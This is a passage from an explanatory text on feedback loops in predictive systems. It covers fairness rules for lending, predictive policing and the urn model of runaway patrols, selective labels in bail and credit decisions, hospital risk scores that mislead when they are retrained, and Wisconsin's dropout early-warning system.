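The result also depends on how the lender measures unfairness. The lender can reduce the rejection rate of the worse-off group, which Valdrighi and colleagues call the Rawlsian option after the philosopher John Rawls. This never lowers approvals in either group. Under the egalitarian option, the lender reduces the gap between the groups, which it can also do by refusing good applicants in the advantaged group. In that case, the fairer rule costs less only if the gain from one group exceeds the loss from the other.

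Valdrighi and colleagues tested both options on the 2003 credit scores, with a default costing five times what a repaid loan earns. Under the egalitarian option, the lender's later loss was lowest when it ignored fairness, because white applicants made up 88% of the population and the lender refused more of them. Under the Rawlsian option, some weight on fairness was always better than none. How much depended on the number of points that a repaid loan added, while a default always took away 150:

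| Points gained by repaying | Smallest sensible weight on fairness | Score cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

Below each of these weights, some fairer rule did at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. The cutoff that ignored fairness was about 655 for Black applicants, and the cutoff for white applicants didn't change. The table also shows how much the answer depends on a number that nobody measured. Like Liu and colleagues, Valdrighi and colleagues assume how scores respond to decisions, and the responses in the other two models are also assumptions. Before relying on any of these results, a lender would need evidence of how its loans affect its own borrowers and would affect the applicants it currently refuses.

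A lending classifier's error rate can fall while borrowers become worse off. A lender's profit depends only on the loans it makes, but a developer who measures accuracy also counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, and a default would cut that to 10%, while repaying would leave it unchanged. If the lender refuses the applicant now, its next decision about them will be wrong half the time. If it approves the loan and the applicant defaults, it can refuse the next one and be wrong only 10% of the time. On average, approving the first loan lowers the later error rate from 50% to 30%, entirely because the borrowers who defaulted have become less likely to repay.

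Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where repaying never raised a score. As the weight on fairness increased, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell while the rule's accuracy improved. A loss based on profit never improved. Some fairness measures can also improve because applicants are worse off. A measure based on equal opportunity counts only the refused applicants who would have repaid. If a refusal hurts people's finances more than a default would, some refused applicants lose the ability to repay and are no longer counted, which can make lending look fairer.

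## Police patrols sent where crime was recorded before

Police patrols can change crime data even if nobody changes their behaviour, because officers discover crimes only in the places they visit. Some police departments use software that plans patrols from past crime records. If those records include crimes found on patrols the software planned, the data it learns from depends partly on its own earlier plans.

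Some crime records don't depend on patrols in this way. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers see for themselves, from reported incidents, which residents tell them about.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum, a statistician, and William Isaac, a political scientist, simulated this problem for Oakland, California, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They used the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that divides a city into small squares and predicts a crime rate for each:

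λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μₙ is the usual rate in square n, and the sum runs over the crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each one adds some risk, where θ sets the amount and ω sets how quickly it fades. The formula comes from research on earthquake aftershocks.

Police records couldn't show where drug crime really happened, so Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population, a list of invented residents who matched the 2010 census by age, sex, race, income and home location. They used a 2011 national health survey to estimate the chance that each kind of person had used illegal drugs in the past year. By this estimate, rates of drug use were similar across the city and across racial groups, at roughly 15%, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard. In a column for the American Mathematical Society, Whitcher quotes the study's finding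 that these areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011, and it picked the same neighbourhoods again. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and other groups at about 1.5 times the white rate.

That disparity came from the old records, without any feedback. Lum and Isaac added feedback in a further run. Isaac (2018) describes this feedback in *Human in the Loop* as a 20% chance each day that police discover extra crimes in a targeted square. The predicted odds of crime in targeted squares then rose relative to those in other squares.

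PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime and that it used crime reports, not arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the researchers' data also included incidents without an arrest. The researchers chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently. Critics also pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, that most drug use happens indoors, and that the feedback result holds wherever people actually use drugs.

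The last reply is correct, but the size of the feedback still depends on the assumed 20% figure. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study used no predictions that a police department had received.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues modelled the feedback loop as draws from an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and visits one each day. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

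Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates, but the old records list 11 crimes in A and 9 in B. The officer goes to A 55% of the time, so the next recorded crime has a 55% chance of coming from A. If it does, A's share of recorded crimes rises to 12/21, or 57.1%. If it comes from B, A's share falls to 11/21, or 52.4%. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is exactly 55%, so the share has no tendency to return to the correct 50%.

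Each new ball moves the share less than the one before, and the share eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. That final share follows a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 9, which has an average of 55% and a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 such cities, A would end up with between 34% and 76% of the patrols. In nearly a third of them, B would end up with more patrols than A. Starting from 1,100 and 900 records, the average is still 55%, but the standard deviation is only about one point, so with a larger archive the final share is likely to stay closer to the original imbalance.

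The result is different when the crime rates differ. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 30% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B, so A has 60% of the crime. If x is A's share of the patrols, its share of the newly recorded crimes is

0.3x / (0.3x + 0.2(1 − x)).

With patrols split equally, the formula gives the correct 60%. But the new records raise x, and the formula gives 69% when x is 60% and 93% when x is 90%. The result is always higher than x until x reaches 100%, because the records reflect both A's higher crime rate and its extra patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share of patrols tends to 100%, even with crime rates of 11% and 10%.

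This basic version can be very slow, so "runaway" is a slightly misleading word for it. If each district starts with 10 records and we ignore chance, A has about 91% of the records after some 38,000 patrols, and 99% only after about 34 million. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn that loses 1% of its balls each day, since PredPol gives old crimes less weight. They used the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting practically all of them.

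Whether sending everyone to A is a mistake depends on the purpose of the patrols. If the only aim is to discover as many crimes as possible, every patrol should go there. Ensign and colleagues instead want patrols in proportion to crime, reasoning that a force just large enough to stop every crime would need to be spread that way. Under either aim, the records understate crime in B, which has 40% of the crime but almost none of the entries.

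### Correcting for the patrols

The correction by Ensign and colleagues filters the prediction software's input without changing the software. When the officer discovers a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. A record from either district therefore has a chance of entering the urn equal to the other district's patrol share.

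On any given day, the probabilities of adding a ball are

A: x × 0.3 × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × 0.2 × x.

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), so their ratio is 0.3 to 0.2 whatever the value of x, and 60% of new balls come from A. As new balls accumulate, they outweigh the original records, and A's share of patrols approaches 60%. In the example with equal crime rates, the same filter brings A's share to 50%.

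If A gets 90% of the patrols, the officer discovers an average of 0.27 crimes a day there and 0.02 in B. The filter keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine-tenths of those from B, leaving 0.027 and 0.018, a split of 60 to 40. This discards about 84% of the discoveries from the software's data, though the police can keep them for other purposes. They could instead keep every record and divide its weight by the district's patrol share, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. But a single crime in a district that gets 1% of the patrols would then count as 100, making the estimates erratic.

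Neither method works for a district that officers never visit, because there are no records to keep or reweight.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to the input of PredPol's algorithm, which they trained each day on the previous 180 days of data from the two Oakland areas. Over 300 simulated years, patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the filter. With it, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value.

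### Crimes that residents report

Residents can report a crime in a district that has no patrol. In the urn model, this pulls the patrols back towards the true crime rates. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, and assuming that residents' reports match the true rates, the final result depends on how much weight the reports get in the data:

| Weight on residents' reports | A's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
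| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 60% |

When crime rates are equal, any positive weight on reports eventually brings the share to 50%. Ensign and colleagues would therefore apply their filter only to discovered crimes.

The assumption about residents' reports is optimistic. If two districts have equal crime, but residents report half of it in A and a quarter in B, a program that uses only their reports will send two-thirds of the patrols to A indefinitely. This happens without a feedback loop, and the filter can't correct the imbalance because the patrols didn't cause it. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated this problem using survey data from Bogotá in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*. Predicted hot spots shifted from high-crime districts where few victims went to the police to districts where more did.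 As a result, some areas got too many patrols and others too few.

It is hard to say in general which groups this favours. Isaac cites research on American victims from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were less likely to report crimes. But The Markup cites a 2012 government report which found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report them.

Residents' reports may also depend on the police. Isaac cites a study in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts, a weak effect. Another study estimated that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers there beat a man named Frank Jude. Heavy policing could therefore raise or lower recorded crime.

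### Evidence from police departments

The best experiment on real patrols took place in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm behind PredPol or a human crime analyst, with the source picked at random and hidden from the officers. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not arrests.

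Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests on the two kinds of day. They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic mix, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. The total number of arrests in each division also stayed about the same. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days:

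| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes (analyst / algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per reported crime did not rise. That explanation is plausible if the patrols themselves didn't generate many of the reports.

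The trial is good evidence that switching from these analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested, but much weaker evidence that the arrests were fair, because the same bias could have affected arrests on both the analysts' days and the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show whether the arrests were systematically biased. Some counts are also small, with only six white people arrested in Southwest's boxes under each condition. Brantingham and Mohler also had a commercial interest, because they helped found PredPol.

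The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the two kinds of day alternated at random within the same division and any gradual distortion of its records would have affected both. The doubling of arrests inside the boxes does show how a loop could arise if a department used arrests as input. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a program uses arrests, or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

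Patrols also make the accuracy of predictions hard to check. If officers visit a box and no crime occurs, the prediction may have been wrong, or the officers may have scared off the offender. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) avoided this problem by using 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, that no patrol had followed up. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

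These percentages make the software look worse than it was, because it issued 80 predictions a day in a city with little more than one relevant crime a day. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, only about 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%, still a poor result for a tool meant to tell officers where to go.

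The Plainfield case provides no evidence about feedback, however, because officials say in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) that they never used the program to direct patrols. This also made it possible to test the program's accuracy.

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Police departments are still trying such tools. 24 Канал's *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция* ("Cameras, algorithms and police") reports that police in Sarasota, Florida, began a pilot in February 2026 to forecast crime and help place patrols. It also describes PoliceAI, a British national centre with £75 million over three years to develop and test many kinds of police AI. According to a German blog post, *Predictive Policing*,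 which summarises an investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates, auditors found that an earlier burglary model in Avon and Somerset was less than 10% accurate over three years.

None of these studies followed a police department for years while it retrained software on the crimes its own patrols discovered. The mathematics shows that a feedback loop can occur, but there is little direct evidence of how strong it is in practice.

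### Outcomes that a decision keeps off the record

Judges and lenders have the same gap in their data, known as the problem of selective labels. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Mistaken releases and loan approvals are easier to detect, because a released defendant may fail to appear and a bad loan ends in default. A lender that retrains on its own records can therefore correct over-optimism much more easily than excessive caution.

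Selective labels also make it hard to compare a new rule with the people it would replace. If an algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to score. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, propose a way around this when courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000. The algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. The outcomes of the other 800 are on record, so the researcher can compare them with those of the stricter judge's 800.

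This method, called contraction, needs no guesses about missing outcomes, but it can only test rules stricter than the most lenient judge. It can't show whether the 100 people that judge jailed would have been safe to release.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the random assignment of judges, along with other methods, to study bail in New York City. From a simulation on past cases, they estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime (including missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. A court that adopted the algorithm would then see outcomes only for the people the algorithm released.

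Missing outcomes can also hide unfairness. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay, and a lender approves 70 of those 80 in one group (87.5%) but only 20 in the other (25%). This is far from equal opportunity. But the lender observes repayment only for applicants it approved, so if it checks only those applicants, it will find an approval rate of 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this measure always shows perfect equality, however unfair the lender is.

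The lender can instead use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but the model's errors then distort the measure. For the gap between the groups' repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

observed gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people. Suppose both groups are equally likely to repay, and the model is right about group 1. In group 0, the lender refuses 60% of applicants, and the model underestimates their repayment rate by 10 percentage points. The lender will then see a gap of 6 points that does not exist. Errors in the other direction could conceal a real one.

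### Exploring on purpose

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means making some decisions at random to learn from them. In the example with discovery rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the police could send 10% of patrols to districts chosen at random and estimate crime rates from those visits alone. The difference between the two estimates would reach twice its standard error after about 150 random visits to each district, which would take roughly 3,000 patrols in all.

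Valdrighi and colleagues build exploration into a lending rule by penalising it for separating accepted and refused applicants too sharply, so that people it would usually refuse keep some chance of approval. Their method then gives extra weight to the outcomes of accepted people who resemble those the rule refuses, much like the reweighting of crime records. In a simulation where repaid loans raise credit scores and defaults lower them, a lender that cared only about profit had a gap of 38 percentage points in equal opportunity. Three existing fairness methods, which measured fairness only on accepted applicants, left gaps of 30 to 41 points. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, compared with 5 for a method given every true outcome.

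Fairness reduced the simulated lender's profit. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money, and on average the profit-seeker ended with about 1,625 and the lender using the new method with about 1,246. In another simulation, of admission to an exam preparation course, no method brought the gap between the groups' pass rates below the target of 5 points.

Real exploration can also harm people who never agreed to an experiment. In the credit-score model by Liu and colleagues, a loan to someone with a 40% chance of repaying lowers their score by 60 points on average. A defendant whom a court releases at random may hurt somebody. Random patrols may also do harm. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

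Refusing to explore also harms the applicants who would have repaid and the defendants who would have returned to court. They are easy to overlook because no record shows that the decision against them was wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues (2020), whom Valdrighi and colleagues cite, argue that a decision-maker who never accepts uncertain cases can get stuck with a bad rule.

One compromise is to explore only among borderline cases. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a version that always refuses applicants whose chance of approval would be below 25% and approves the rest at random, each with their own chance. In the lending simulation, the lender did better than under full exploration, with 1,326 units, but the gap was 5 points instead of 3. Applicants below the cutoff bear the risk, because a lender that always refuses them can't find out whether it has misjudged them.

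## Risk scores that trigger help, in hospitals and schools

A hospital's risk score is meant to change outcomes, whereas patrols and bail decisions leave some outcomes unrecorded. If a high score leads doctors to treat a patient and the treatment prevents the complication, the score looks like a false alarm.

### Retraining on patients whom the score helped

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain profile develop a complication, and a treatment halves that risk. A hospital introduces a risk score, and its doctors treat everyone who scores above 30%. In the first year, these patients score 40%, get the treatment, and develop the complication 20% of the time. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, and the score for the same kind of patient falls to 20%. This is below the threshold, so doctors stop treating these patients and their risk returns to 40%. The next retraining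 restores the original score, and the cycle repeats.

With 1,000 such patients a year, the number of complications alternates between 200 and 400. If the hospital never retrained its model, there would be 200 every year.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in a 2019 article that prognostic models would become victims of their own success. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out the mathematics. The first model estimates the risk of an outcome Y for a patient with features X:

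E[Y | X].

The second model learns from a period when doctors could see the first model's score, ρ₀, so it estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)],

where "do" stands for calculating the score and giving it to the doctors. The new score is correct for a hospital that still uses the old one, but installing it removes the old one.

Liley and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts emergency admissions from English health records. They imagine that family doctors receive the scores each January and that analysts train a new model each December. Suppose a drug raises the risk of admission, and doctors take high-scoring patients off it. When the analysts compare January's prescriptions with the admissions that followed, the drug looks safer than it is, because many of the patients listed as taking it had stopped.

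Doctors may also increase care gradually as the score rises, instead of switching at a threshold. Suppose their care lowers the risk by half the score. A patient with an untreated risk of 40% first scores 40%. Repeated retraining then gives scores of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, approaching about 26.7%. If care instead lowers the risk by the full score, the scores alternate between 40% and 0%. Liley and colleagues prove that, if the response is smooth and a higher score always brings more care, exactly one score equals the risk that results when doctors act on it. As with the lender's stable rule, repeated retraining approaches that score if the response is weak enough.

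Retraining can also misdirect a scarce treatment. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of complications that treatment would halve, another 100 have a 30% risk that treatment wouldn't change, and the hospital can treat only 100 people. The first model ranks the 40% group higher, so the hospital treats that group and sees 50 complications, 20 among the treated patients and 30 among the others. In the hospital's records, the two groups now have risks of 20% and 30%. The retrained model therefore ranks the second group higher, the hospital treats patients who can't benefit, and complications rise to 70. Liley and colleagues show that even when retraining converges, the resulting score doesn't generally make the best use of limited care.

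### When a better model looks worse

If doctors act on an old model's predictions, a hospital may wrongly conclude that the new model is bad. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, the first model sorts patients into two groups and assigns one group a risk of 73% and the other 20%. The second model, a logistic regression, can match the true risks exactly. If nobody acted on either model, the first model's predictions would miss the true risk by an average of 12.4 percentage points, and the second's by 5.6.

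In the simulation, however, doctors shift care from patients with low scores to patients with high ones. The second model, fit to records from that period, misses the true risk by 19.7 points, probably because the true risk now drops sharply where the first model's score jumps, and a logistic regression can't reproduce that. A hospital that compared 12.4 with 19.7 might keep the worse type of model. Liley and colleagues recommend testing both models on data from the same period, which helps separate a fault in the new model from the effect of the doctors' actions.

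### Accurate scores that lead to worse care

When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, doctors may reserve it for patients with the best chances rather than those with the worst outlook. Fybish and Susnjak warn that a high score from a model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that helps decide who may use ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose the hospital excludes patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, and this rules out people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may get worse without ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out.

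A common check on deployed models can miss this kind of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

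To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with it and 30 without it. Before the hospital used the model, everyone got radiotherapy.

Hospitals often measure discrimination, meaning how well a model separates patients with different outcomes, by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a model that uses one yes/no feature,

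AUC = ½(sensitivity + specificity).

Sensitivity is the share of survivors with the better score, and specificity is the share of deaths with the worse score. Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones. Sensitivity was therefore 0.583 and specificity 0.625, and the AUC, which here is their average, was 0.60. After the change, 70 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 70 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones. The AUC rose to 0.70, although 20 more patients died.

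The complication warning from the first example can have the opposite result. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of complications without treatment, another 100 have a 10% risk, and nobody got the treatment before the warning existed.

| Model | Change in care | AUC before | AUC after | Result among 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | Doctors stop treating the group with worse predicted survival | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20 more deaths |
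| Complication warning | Doctors start treating the high-risk group | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer complications |

A hospital that judged the models by AUC alone would keep the harmful one and withdraw the helpful one.

In a setting this simple, a hospital that knows how it treated patients before can tell from the change in AUC whether deploying the model helped or harmed them. Only one group's treatment changed, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. In the radiotherapy case, a higher AUC can only mean that the patients with poor prospects did even worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the eight possible combinations of earlier treatment, kind of outcome and change in AUC. Of the four in which the AUC rises, two indicate harm and two indicate benefit. Few hospitals would meet all three conditions for using this method, which are that the model uses one yes/no feature, the hospital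 previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

### What calibration can reveal

Hospitals also check calibration, meaning whether, for example, 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes. Doctors either treated everyone as before or changed treatment only where it has no effect. The researchers call such a model useless for treatment decisions, though it could still help patients plan.

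If a model changes outcomes, its predictions should therefore become inaccurate for the patients whose treatment changed, and the direction of the error shows whether they did better or worse than predicted. In the warning example, the predicted risk is 40% and the observed risk is 20%, so patients did better. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of these patients survive. The difference between predicted and observed outcomes measures the effect of using the model only if nothing else, such as other treatments or hospital policies, changed at the same time.

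Doctors can also learn nothing from a prediction that comes true, even if it did no harm. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from 100 patients because a model predicts that they will die, and all 100 die. The records look the same whether treatment would have saved 30 of them or none. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that the problem includes cases where treatment would have made no difference, because acting on the prediction still affected how the patients died.

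### Predicting the risk without treatment

The retraining problem in the first example would disappear if the model estimated what would happen *without* treatment. The patient's score would stay at 40% however many similar patients the hospital treated, and doctors would continue the treatment. A second estimate, of 20% with treatment, would show how much treatment lowers the patient's risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommended models of this kind in the 2023 preprint of their paper. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that the bank whose interest rates cause defaults could predict the risk of default at each possible rate.

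If a clinical trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, the hospital can correct its records with simple arithmetic. A 20% risk among treated patients would have been 40% without treatment. This correction is valid only if the hospital recorded who got the treatment and the treatment has the same effect on its patients as it had in the trial.

Without a trial, the hospital has to compare treated and untreated patients in its own records, which can mislead. Suppose patients with the same recorded profile have an average risk of 40% without treatment, but half of them are sicker than their records show. The sicker half have a risk of 60% without treatment and 30% with it, while the others have risks of 20% and 10%. If doctors can see who looks sicker and treat only those patients, the records will show complications in 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. The treatment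 will then appear to do harm, and the estimated untreated risk will be 20% instead of 40%. If doctors treat everyone with this profile, the records will have no untreated patients to learn from.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would help with the intensive-care examples, but doctors who ignore a poor prognosis usually have a reason, such as a patient who looks stronger than expected from the chart. These patients' survival rate may therefore overestimate how well other patients with a poor prognosis would do if treated.

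A less obvious approach is to keep the old score and use the new one alongside it. In the first example, the old score of 40% would still trigger the treatment, and the new score of 20% would correctly show the risk remaining after treatment. Doctors could then decide whether the patient needs more care. Liley and colleagues analyse this approach in a part of their preprint that was not peer reviewed. In a simplified version, it can bring every patient to about the same level of risk, but with some kinds of response the scores fluctuate chaotically. It could also become very expensive, because nothing limits how much care doctors add.

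### Patients whose care ignores the score

The hospital can avoid most of this guesswork with a holdout group, a random selection of patients whose doctors don't see the score. It trains each new model on these patients' records, which show what happens under ordinary care. Doctors may still treat some of these patients on their own judgement, so the model learns the risk under care without the score, which can be lower than the risk with no treatment.

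A holdout group also works as a clinical trial. Because the hospital selects the group at random, comparing outcomes between these patients and the rest gives good evidence of whether the score helps.

The objection is that patients in the holdout group lose any benefit of the score, which is why Liley and colleagues call for careful thought about the ethics. The smallest useful group depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. To estimate a risk of 40% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

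n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 369

patients with that profile. If each of them loses a treatment that would have cut the risk by 20 percentage points, about 74 will have a complication that they could have avoided.

But a larger group also produces a better model for everyone else. Suppose a hospital system has N patients a year and holds out n of them. Each held-out patient has an extra risk k, while each of the others has an extra risk a/n because the model learned from limited data. The expected number of avoidable complications is

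kn + (N − n)a/n,

which is lowest when n = √(aN/k).

For example, suppose N is 100,000 and the score would lead doctors to treat one patient in ten, lowering that patient's risk by 20 percentage points. The average loss for a held-out patient is then k = 0.02. Suppose also that a model trained on 1,000 patients would cause 5 avoidable complications per 1,000 people, so a = 5. The best size is 5,000:

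| Holdout group | Avoidable complications in the group | Avoidable complications among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 20 | 420 |

If the population were four times as large, the best holdout group would only double, to 10,000, or 2.5% of patients instead of 5%. A real hospital would have to estimate a and k, and the error may not fall in exact proportion to 1/n. The hospital would also have to give more weight to severe complications if some do much more damage than others.

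This calculation treats a complication as equally bad whoever has it. A held-out patient may reasonably object to bearing extra risk so that others get a better model, especially if they never agreed to it. The objection is weaker before anyone knows whether the score helps, because the patients outside the held-out group may be the ones at extra risk. It strengthens once evidence shows a benefit, because the hospital is then knowingly withholding something useful.

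Doctors may also apply what they have learned from the score to patients in the holdout group, which would make the difference between the groups look too small. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, in which some doctors or clinics have access to the model and others don't, so no doctor has to treat some patients with the score and others without it. Such a trial usually needs more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another.

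### Rules for updating medical models

Regulators have to decide whether a medical model can change after they approve it. According to Liley and colleagues, European rules at the time of their paper treated an updated score as a new tool that needed its own evaluation. This could catch a harmful update before doctors used it, but every update required a new study. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed allowing updates as long as the developer monitored performance. Liley and colleagues thought this approach could be "seriously flawed."

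In 2021 the FDA published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, and in 2023 it published principles for planned changes to such devices. Both documents mention monitoring for safety after launch, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that this monitoring seems to focus mostly on predictive performance. They say the same of a European Medicines Agency reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines.

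In the first example, such monitoring could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The model predicts a 40% risk, the hospital observes 20%, and the difference looks like ordinary drift. If the approved plan calls for retraining when predictions become inaccurate, following it would lower the score and stop a treatment that works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that monitoring may also need to track how treatments and patients' outcomes change.

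### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools use risk scores much as hospitals do, and Wisconsin provides a large test of whether such warnings help. In 2012, the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). Each year, DEWS estimates the probability that each public school student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income, race and school size. School counsellors mainly use the results to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first.

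Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The system ranked them well (AUC 0.80). About 97% of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those it labelled moderate-risk and less than 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

The predicted probabilities were much too low. White students with an 80% chance of graduating got a score of about 35%, and non-white students with the same chance got about 60%. A successful warning system would also make students do better than predicted, but these errors are far larger than any plausible effect of the warnings. They also matter for fairness, because a school that helped students in order of their scores would put white students ahead of non-white students who were equally likely to graduate.

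Perdomo and colleagues used the labeling rule to test whether the warnings helped. The department chose a threshold of 0.785, and the system allows a margin of error of about 0.03. A student is high-risk if their score plus the margin is below the threshold, low-risk if their score minus the margin is above it, and moderate-risk otherwise. The cutoff for high-risk is therefore about 0.755, so a student with a score of 0.754 is high-risk and one with 0.756 is moderate-risk, although their scores are almost identical.

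Without the labels, the graduation rate should change smoothly with the score, so a jump at the cutoff is probably an effect of the label. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The researchers fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side of the cutoff, using only students within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. The comparison assumes that nobody deliberately moves students across the cutoff. Officials in Colombia ruined the same kind of comparison by moving families across one.

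| Change in label | Students near the line | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

The high-risk label may have had no effect or a large benefit. An increase of 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. With about twice as many students near the cutoff, the researchers could have distinguished an effect of that size from zero. The estimate applies only to students close to the cutoff and may not hold for a student with a score of 0.3.

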